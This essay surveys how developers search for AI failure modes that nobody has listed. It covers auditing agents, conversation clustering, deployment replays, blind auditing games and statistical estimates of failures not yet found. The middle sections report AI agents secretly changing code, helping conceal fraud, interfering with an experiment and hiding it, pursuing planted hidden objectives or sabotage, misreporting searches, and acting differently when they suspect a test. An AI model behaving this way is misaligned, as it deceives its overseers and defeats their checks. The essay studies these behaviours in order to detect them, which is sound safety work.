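They consider it impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm, and they choose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They say their aspect-by-aspect analysis can uncover "unknown knowns" and "known unknowns", but they don't promise that it will find unknown unknowns. For those, they recommend exploring failure modes, repeating the assessment and leaving a generous margin in the risk estimate. This is slightly too modest, because assessors can work out hazards that were unknown unknowns to them by extending what is already understood. But the hazards they find this way will mostly be close to ones people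 already understand.

### What a team can see before launch

Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98 per cent agreed that companies building the most advanced AI should assess risks before releasing a model, and 94 per cent agreed that they should do so before training it. The case for starting early is mostly common sense. At the planning stage, the shop can limit total refunds with a few lines of code. After the bad weekend, it has to add the same limit, try to recover the money and deal with honest customers whose refunds it has frozen. But a team with 40 entries in its register may spend weeks on dangers that would never have arisen, because before launch it has little evidence about which ones those are.

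An early assessment also has less information to draw on. Some risks are clear as soon as somebody describes the use. If customers will type in personal details, there is a privacy risk whichever model the shop buys. Other risks depend on information that is not available yet, such as the chosen model's documentation of its training data. Piorkowski and colleagues divided their questions into stages partly for this reason, and partly because the people who know the answers change during the project. The gap between assessment and harm is widest for developers of general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues observe that these developers often assess a model early in its life, while many of the harms appear only after other companies have built it into products that are widely used.

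So the register needs to be reopened, but it is hard to know when. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that it record the assumptions behind each round of identification and the methods used, as well as the risks. If the shop's register notes that the team assumed human customers and a limit of £200, a manager who raises the limit to £1,000 in the spring can see which conclusions no longer hold. AISI might have revisited its outdated judgement sooner if it had written down its assumption about what models would do with internet access and given somebody the job of reading it.

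Even a team that does all this is working from a description of the assistant, which contains only what people know or can infer. Betley and colleagues found a connection between writing insecure code and praising dictators by training a model and asking it questions. No guide word applied to "writes insecure code" would have led anyone to that connection.

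## Searching a model for failures nobody has listed

Instead of working from a description, evaluators can run the system and see what it does, as Betley and colleagues did. But someone has to write the inputs and define what counts as a bad output. A sycophancy test, for example, needs prompts likely to elicit flattery and a definition of flattery. Nobody can write such prompts or definitions for a failure they haven't thought of.

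Open-ended search reduces this difficulty but does not remove it. A developer can try so many varied inputs that some cause failures nobody had in mind. The developer can also reward searchers for surprising finds, which discourages them from reporting the same familiar faults. A third method is to collect what users and the model have already written, have a program group similar items, and then name the groups. With each method, somebody still chooses where the inputs come from and who or what examines the outputs.

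### Paying people to find confident errors

Early work on this problem concerned classifiers, for which an unknown unknown is a confident error. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost considered a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisements don't appear beside it. Less than 0.1 per cent of pages contain hate speech. If the classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of both hateful and harmless pages, an inspector would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it labelled harmless. Checking the pages the classifier is least sure about finds errors faster, but it directs inspectors away from the confident errors.

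The researchers instead paid online workers to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. Their early designs failed. Workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's result immediately. Many workers then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easy to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. In the final design, each type of error had its own task, trusted judges checked the submissions, and the payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, to a maximum of 50 cents.

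With this design, 27 per cent of the pages workers submitted in the hate-speech task were classifier errors, compared with 9 per cent of the pages inspectors checked in a sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence levels. For a second classifier, which screened for adult content, the figures were 25 and 16 per cent. The comparison favours the workers somewhat, because they could see the verdict and discard a page before submitting it, and the percentages don't account for the time they spent looking. The severity of the errors is more persuasive, because in a quarter of those the workers found, the classifier had passed an offensive page as harmless with complete confidence. The errors also tended to form coherent groups, which suggests that the workers had found whole subjects the classifier missed.

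### Using early finds to direct the search

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used an algorithm to choose where to look for a model's failures. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. Such a classifier can learn to classify by colour alone and confidently label a white dog as a cat.

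The algorithm needs no access to the training data or the classifier's workings. It starts with the items that the classifier has confidently put in one class, such as "cat", a person who can give the true answer for any item, and a limit on how many times it may ask. It then works as follows:

1. Sort the items into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores.
2. Ask the person about one random item from each group.
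3. Give each group $i$ a score $\bar{u}_i + b_i$. The average reward $\bar{u}_i$ counts 1 for every error found, less a charge for the person's time. The bonus $b_i$ is larger for groups the algorithm has sampled less.
4. Ask about a random item from the group with the highest score, update the scores, and repeat until the limit is reached.

The bonus stops the algorithm from settling too early on the first productive group. Its formula is $b_i = \sqrt{2\ln(\sum_j N_j)/N_i}$, where $N_i$ is roughly the number of items sampled from group $i$. Suppose the algorithm has sampled 100 questions. One group has produced 30 errors from 40 questions, so its score, ignoring costs, is 0.75 + 0.48 = 1.23. A second group has produced one error from four questions and scores 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77, so the algorithm draws its next question from the second group. The algorithm also gives less weight to old results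 as a group empties, because each error it finds leaves one fewer to find.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on the pictures and on three collections of text, allowing it to check 20 per cent of the items. In the picture test, it repeatedly sampled groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely sampled the white cats, because the classifier got those right. It did better than checking items at random, checking the least certain ones, or checking those least like the training pictures. Its second stage, which chooses the group to sample, beat the standard alternatives on three of the four collections and came a close second on the other.

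The method works only if errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge, it is no better than searching blindly. They also suggest an extension that would encourage the algorithm to find new types of error by rewarding it less for further examples of a type already found. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later combined the two lines of work by deriving simple rules that approximate a classifier's confident predictions and giving them to online workers as a challenge.

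These methods are harder to apply to generative models. A person can say whether a picture shows a dog, but a request for advice has no single correct answer to compare with the model's, so whoever reads the advice has to notice that something is wrong with it.

### Questioning the model without a script

In open-ended red teaming, experts are given access to a model and a broad task, such as finding anything it does that would worry a pharmacist. They ask questions, follow up on odd answers, and produce transcripts with an explanation of what went wrong. The developer doesn't have to specify the failure in advance but must choose the experts, and a team of pharmacists will probably not notice a flaw in the model's code. Experts can notice problems that no scoring rule covers, as OpenAI's testers did when they felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off. But they can read only a small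 share of what a model might write, and their unease is hard to act on until somebody can describe its cause.

AI agents can now do much of the questioning. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this, in October 2025. A researcher gives it seed instructions, which are plain-language descriptions of situations to explore. For the clothes shop's refund assistant, a seed might ask for a customer who has already had a refund and wants another. An auditor model then plays the customer, invents the order records and simulates the payment tool's replies. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores each transcript on scales such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the worst ones. The researcher still has to supply the seeds and choose the scales.

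In a pilot with 111 seeds and 14 models, several models tried to report wrongdoing at invented companies to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic had already described whistleblowing by its models, so this was a new detail of a known failure mode. An earlier agent, which Anthropic built to look for unspecified problems in Claude 4, provides a better example of finding something unlisted. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, it found what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift towards spiritual themes. Few risk registers would have listed this state, though it was far from catastrophic.

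In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to explore simulated workplaces and described four kinds of failure. Agents secretly changed code, helped users conceal fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information. In 19 of 20 runs of one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an experiment it had objected to, and in 11 it hid the interference. The researchers had imagined each scenario beforehand, and they revised this one repeatedly while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They therefore warn against ranking models by these rates, because a model with a low rate might have failed under a slightly different version.

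### Finding patterns in real conversations

Users supply inputs that no red team would invent. But they send millions of messages a day, many of them private, so staff can't read them all. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in these messages.

An analyst gives Clio a sample of conversations and a question about each one, such as what task the user wanted done. A language model writes a short answer for each conversation, leaving out personal details. A program converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and groups the answers whose numbers are close together. A model then titles each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so the analyst can start from a few dozen broad subjects and move down to thousands of narrow ones. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

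One group contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would probably have passed them all. Investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and the company removed the accounts. Clio also exposed faults in Anthropic's safety filters, which had flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, and had often missed sexually explicit translations.

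Anthropic also used Clio specifically to look for unknown unknowns, both after releasing a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. There is little evidence that it found any. Tamkin and colleagues say that the computer-use results helped staff improve safeguards, but they don't describe a new type of harm. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited.

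To test Clio's accuracy, its developers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. That is a good result for common subjects, but a dangerous failure may occur only once. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. At the clothes shop, it could reveal 300 people using the same false story about a lost parcel but would probably miss the first person to try it.

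The analyst's question also limits what Clio can find. If the shop grouped conversations by what customers wanted, correct and incorrect refunds would end up in the same group. To find the mistakes, the shop would need to ask what the assistant did, and probably what happened to the money afterwards, which the conversation may not show.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Clio can study only models that people are already using. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses past conversations to examine a model before its release. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds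 of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. They write a fixed grading instruction for each item on the list and use it to forecast how often the behaviour will occur. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations to check the forecasts.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They knew of only one significant new type of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during that time, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The audit detected this when they later simulated the GPT-5.1 release, so they conclude that it would have detected it before the launch. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test.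 They themselves call the evidence limited.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. Where the frequency of a behaviour changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were on average no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real service. If such differences can make researchers greatly underestimate a failure they are looking for, they could also make them miss an unknown one completely.

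Sample size is another limit. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Old conversations may also fail to test a new model's new abilities. If the clothes shop lets its assistant change delivery addresses for the first time, no earlier customer will have asked it to do so.

Replays are harder still when the model acts on other systems. Running an unreleased agent on a real database could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, so the researchers had another model simulate the tools' replies. They gave it a copy of the original code and records of past tool use, which made the simulations realistic enough that a model asked to pick the real run from a real and simulated pair did no better than chance.

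Most people outside the large developers have no such collection of private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. An independent tester could get a rough estimate this way, at least for ordinary chat.

### Comparing one model with another

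A developer can also compare a new model with the previous version by giving both the same varied prompts and grouping the differences in their answers. If OpenAI had done this with the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, using ordinary requests for advice, it might have noticed the extra flattery before anyone wrote a sycophancy test. But someone still has to choose the prompts and judge which differences matter, and the comparison can't reveal a fault that both models share.

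Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. In a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, cited in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent that did this identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Knowing the subject narrows the search for failures, but it would not by itself have revealed emergent misalignment.

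### Searching for a fault somebody planted

How well these searches work is hard to measure because nobody knows how many faults a real model has. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known of these blind auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One team trained a language model to give answers that reward models would wrongly favour because of their biases, and not to reveal this objective. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that the biases were fictional, so an outsider could not detect them from the answers alone. In one later investigation, an agent found that the model recommended bottled water too often, though a reader who saw one such recommendation would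 have had no reason to think it strange.

Four other teams then investigated the model. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they used behavioural tests, analysis of the training data, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Three teams found the hidden objective, and some also identified particular biases. They relied heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the data and did not find the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but the result should worry anyone who relies on outside testers, who seldom see a developer's training data.

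Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent equipped with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It solved the problem in only 13 per cent of attempts, partly because it stuck to its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. A different agent, the one that explored Claude 4, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models, but people had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

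Sheshadri and colleagues extended the exercise to 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, and trained all the models not to confess. An investigating agent questioned each model repeatedly with different tools, then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

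| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts that Petri produced from its standard seeds | 30.9% |
| A helper model that wrote varied openings for the tested model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper model that got the tested model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied varied text for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |

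The most successful tools all made the search more varied. One, for example, asked the model to write the user's side of the conversation. The model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent checked how it treated them and found that it gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The ordinary chat agent had rarely found this behaviour.

Planted faults differ from natural ones in ways that could make them easier or harder to find. Narrow extra training leaves clear traces inside a model, so a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises gradually from ordinary training. But the researchers trained their models to conceal the faults, whereas GPT-4o's sycophancy was visible to anyone who talked to it for long enough. Success also depended heavily on the training method. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest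 group of models to 22.2 per cent for the hardest, so a developer can't use any single figure to estimate what share of natural faults it would find.

The agents also knew from their instructions that there was a behaviour to identify, an advantage that real testers lack. A developer examining a new model doesn't know how many faults it has, if any, and no one will confirm a correct guess. Moreover, somebody had to think of each fault in order to plant it, so these experiments can't measure how well a search finds failures that nobody has imagined.

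### What a search can overlook

Automated agents depend heavily on their starting prompts. In the AuditBench experiment, Petri's standard starting prompts focused on situations such as opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the resulting transcripts asked fewer questions of their own, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the transcripts. They found a model that agreed with users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But the transcripts also redirected their attention, and their success with a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37.

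Writing more seeds helps, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70. Its developers say that most of the time they spend on seeds goes to brainstorming, and they recommend drawing ideas from real incidents, research papers and conversations with colleagues. These sources are sensible, but the taxonomies and registers came from them too. The auditor may still stray into something new while following a seed, so its transcripts are worth reading even when the scores look normal.

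A judge may also misinterpret the evidence it has. One AuditBench model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this accurately, but the investigating agents mistook it for sycophancy, a more familiar problem, and missed the planted behaviour. A judge that scores only known kinds of harm may well mistake a new kind for a known one, or give it a low score on every scale.

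A program that summarises thousands of transcripts can also leave out clear evidence. In another blind game, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, but its overall reports and average scores clearly exposed only one of the saboteurs. Bowman, acting as the human auditor, then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two saboteurs that the agent's overall reports had omitted. Bowman was looking for sabotage, a named risk, in models that had not been trained to hide it, so a subtler or less expected fault would have been harder to find. One of the more useful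 scoring scales covered bizarre behaviour in general, so nobody had to specify the behaviour in advance.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It correctly identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts in each of six groups of standard tests. But it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones, so replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a transcript is from a test. Many of those clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions.

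A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so researchers also count how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may just write its suspicions down less often, and the figures do not show which. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Anthropic's did when they attacked real organisations while writing that they were in a simulation.

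More realistic tests help to some extent. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. These changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. They also made opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous, so some models missed them and the tests revealed less. Anthropic has since released an add-on that runs Petri's tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic left in some clues, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, because the tests need them to create an opportunity for misbehaviour.

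## Estimating what is still unfound, and why the list cannot be completed

A search for a model's failures usually stops because time or money has run out. The developer then has to decide whether to release the model, keep looking or change the design, and the right choice depends partly on how much the search missed. Nobody can name the missed failures, but the ones found sometimes give enough information to estimate how many more there are, or how often they will occur.

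### What one-off failures reveal

Suppose the clothes shop's testers have collected 400 failures of the refund assistant and sorted them into kinds, or failure modes. Some kinds occurred dozens of times, and 18 occurred only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 18 divided by 400, or 4.5 per cent. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing.

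To see why it works, suppose each of the 400 failures is written on a card, and the cards are shuffled and dealt out. The last card shows a new kind of failure only if it is one of the 18 one-offs, and the chance of that is 18 in 400. If the 401st failure comes from the same source as the others, it should be about as likely to be new as the 400th was.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper that adapts the method to invented facts, reviews the estimate's accuracy. With $N$ failures, the estimate is on average too high by at most $1/N$, which is a quarter of a percentage point for the 400 failures here. A single estimate can be much less accurate. Whatever the true frequencies are, its error is at most $1/N + 2.42\sqrt{\ln(4/\gamma)/N}$ with a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. For 400 failures and 95 per cent certainty, this limit is 26 percentage points, so the true value could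 be anywhere from zero to about 30 per cent. With 40,000 failures, the limit falls to 2.5 points. The limit covers the worst case, and the usual error with 400 failures is probably only a point or two, but a team with a few hundred failures should still treat its figure as rough.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the same statistics to fuzzers, programs that find software faults by trying huge numbers of generated inputs. Ecologists had spent decades learning to estimate the number of insect species in a forest from a sample, and Böhme treated each kind of program behaviour as a species. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of computing, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran. This is encouraging because the fuzzer concentrated on inputs resembling those that had already produced something new, much as a human tester follows up an odd answer, rather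 than sampling at random.

However, the estimate covers only failures that the search can reach. If every tester writes in English, 4.5 per cent is the chance that the next failure found in English will be of a new kind, and the chance in Somali remains unknown. The estimate also leaves out failures that testers saw but did not recognise. Nor does it show how many kinds remain, since a 4.5 per cent chance could come from a single kind or from a thousand very rare ones. A formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984 gives a rough minimum for that number, based on how many kinds were seen exactly once and exactly twice. If nine kinds had been seen twice, alongside the 18 seen once, the minimum would be $18^2/(2 \times 9)$, or 18 more kinds. None of these figures measures how much harm the missing kinds could do.

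The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide failures into kinds. It is zero if they put all 400 under "wrong answer", because there are then no one-offs, and 100 per cent if they treat every differently worded mistake as a separate kind, because all 400 are then one-offs. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in data from wearable sensors. About 1,500 short recordings were first sorted into 14 activities, then divided by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement into 78 categories. The finer division increased the share of the data in categories with few examples.

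When they divided the recordings even more finely, about 95 per cent of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they take this as evidence that the problem is general. But if the categories are fine enough, any sample that small will have only a few examples in almost every one, so the 95 per cent may mostly reflect their choice of categories. Testers can reduce this problem by defining the categories before they start counting and checking how much the estimate changes with coarser ones.

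### Sending in a second team

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how software companies can use this method, known as capture-recapture. One team looks for faults and leaves them unfixed, then a second team searches and counts how many of the same faults it finds.

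Suppose Team A finds 40 faults in the refund assistant, Team B finds 30, and 12 faults are on both lists. Team B has found 12 of Team A's 40, or 30 per cent. If it is just as good at finding the faults that Team A missed, its 30 faults are 30 per cent of the total, so there are about 100:

$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Together, the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 faults, which leaves about 42 of the estimated 100 unfound. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is small. With nine faults in common, the estimated total would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80.

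A bigger problem is that Team B is usually more likely to find the faults Team A found than the ones Team A missed. Suppose there are 200 faults. Two teams searching independently would have only about six in common. But if both have read the same papers and try the same tricks, they might have 12 in common, and the formula would give 100, half the true number. There could also be another 300 faults that neither team can find, and the estimate would not change.

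Red teams tend to think alike. *STAR* (2024), a paper on making red teaming more systematic, warns that testers who are free to explore often concentrate on familiar or easily exploited faults, especially if they are paid for easily identified harms. Separating the teams doesn't fully solve this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss programs that separate teams wrote to do the same job. These programs tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder for everyone. Faults likewise differ in how hard they are to find, so even red teams that never communicate will find many of the same easy ones.

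The estimate can also be too high if the teams look in different places. A team of pharmacists and a team of programmers, for example, may find few faults in common, and if they find none in common, the formula gives no estimate. For two ordinary red teams, though, it is safer to treat 100 as a minimum. The calculation also assumes the system stays the same during both searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* notes that if programmers change the code quickly, they may add faults faster than the teams can find them.

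### When the tests find nothing

When a test produces no failures, a developer can still ask how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If each trial independently has a probability $p$ of failing, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest $p$ that leaves a 5 per cent chance of no failures, set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. This gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

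After 10,000 trials with no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show whether it is. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure.

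The trials also have to be independent and similar to real use. If the 10,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 basic questions, they may be worth little more than 100 trials, which would raise the limit to 3 in 100. Whoever or whatever checks the replies must also be able to recognise a failure. If the shop's automatic marker checks only the size of each refund, it will pass a reply that also reveals another customer's address, so ten thousand passes would put no limit on how often the assistant leaks addresses. For an unknown unknown, the rule of three works only if the checker would notice a problem that nobody told it to look for.

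### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Finding a failure doesn't show how common it is either. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes this point about red teaming.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. Their method relies on the variation in a model's replies to the same query. A query that gets a safe reply in one attempt might get a dangerous one once in a thousand. They call the probability of a dangerous reply the query's elicitation probability. Two queries may both look harmless after one reply each, even if one has a much higher elicitation probability.

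The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each query in a sample of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rarely a query scores that high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score of a much rarer query, such as the worst in 100,000.

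The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. The theory allows three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume their data follow the one called Gumbel.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, or 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. However, the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers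 pay special attention to low forecasts because they can give a developer "a false sense of security".

They also estimated the chance of at least one dangerous reply when users send each query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent. A developer that tested only 100 of those queries, once each, would almost certainly see no dangerous replies.

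The forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they did not test this because it would have cost too much. They drew the sample and the larger set from the same source. Real users may start asking for new things, and attackers adapt to the model's defences, so forecasts for a released model could be less accurate.

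The method also takes a lot of computation, since measuring small probabilities directly can require hundreds of replies to each query. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes earlier work in which researchers changed a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then corrected the estimate for this change. For replies with a probability of around 1 in 10,000, this approach needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

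But all of these methods need a definition of the behaviour being counted, so they improve estimates of known unknowns and can't help with a behaviour that nobody has described.

### What thirty years of software testing showed

Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced the limits of testing long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli, in the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers testing one copy continuously would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, and 114 years even with 10,000 copies.

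A possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, measure how quickly the program improves, and project the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding just the last bug before the program reached the target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They calculated that someone who has watched a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should put the chance of another $t$ hours without failure at $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and of another 10,000, 9 per cent. Better evidence about how the program works can justify more confidence, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence rather than the test.

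They also explained that testing has diminishing returns because programmers find and fix the frequent faults early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. In one military control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Each repair can also introduce a new fault.

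Most AI developers can accept failure rates far higher than one in a billion. The clothes shop may be satisfied if 1 refund in 1,000 is wrong, and it can test for that. Evidence about a popular model also builds up quickly, because a failure that occurs once in a million uses will happen about 100 times a day if the model is used 100 million times a day. But this evidence comes from real customers after the release, and it becomes less relevant with each update to the model. It also doesn't help with a failure that must not happen even once, such as giving someone the missing step in making a biological weapon.

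Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that faster computers have eased part of the problem, because engineers can now simulate far more use than they could in 1993. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is reliable. The same doubts apply to replayed conversations and AI judges. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

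### Why nobody can certify the list

A stronger claim is that no one could certify a list of failure modes as complete, however much effort they put in. The argument is that risk identification works from some description of the system, every description leaves things out, and the system and its surroundings keep changing.

The first premise is obvious for methods like HAZOP. It also applies to red teaming, though less obviously because the testers use the real model. Their choices of prompts and of what counts as a bad answer amount to a partial description of how people will use the model and what could go wrong. To avoid choosing, they would have to try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens, and someone would have to judge every answer.

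Descriptions leave things out, which matters when we can't tell which details are safe to ignore. A building's fire plan can omit the colour of the doors because we understand how fires spread. Nobody understands neural networks well enough to make the same judgement about them. For example, describing GPT-4o's fine-tuning data as insecure code would not have warned anyone about emergent misalignment.

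Mathematical proof doesn't solve this. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and either may differ in reality. A computer can check every step of a proof that the refund assistant never pays more than £200 per order, but not whether the shop and the warehouse staff define an order the same way.

The last premise means that even a complete list would go out of date. Freezing the model would not prevent this, because its users and the software around it would keep changing.

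If the premises are right, nobody can show that the list is complete today, and a list that happened to be complete might not stay complete. A team might find every serious failure mode, but it couldn't know that it had. Estimates are still worth making because the list could be missing one trivial failure or a hundred terrible ones, and we can't learn which from the argument alone.

### A probability for "none of the above"

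An incomplete list is also a problem for Bayesian reasoning, in which a person assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and revises them as evidence arrives. The probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so if the set contains only the explanations someone has thought of, every other explanation in effect gets a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate this with a food inspector who tests five of a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions, and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. If the inspector initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, the standard calculation now gives a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent that the kitchen is careless.

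Then the inspector realises that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. Suppose the inspector puts the chance of this before testing at 1 in 1,000. After the five positive results, the probability that the strips are contaminated is about 86 per cent. The inspector had been nearly certain about the kitchen because they had left out this explanation, and more positive tests would only have made them more certain.

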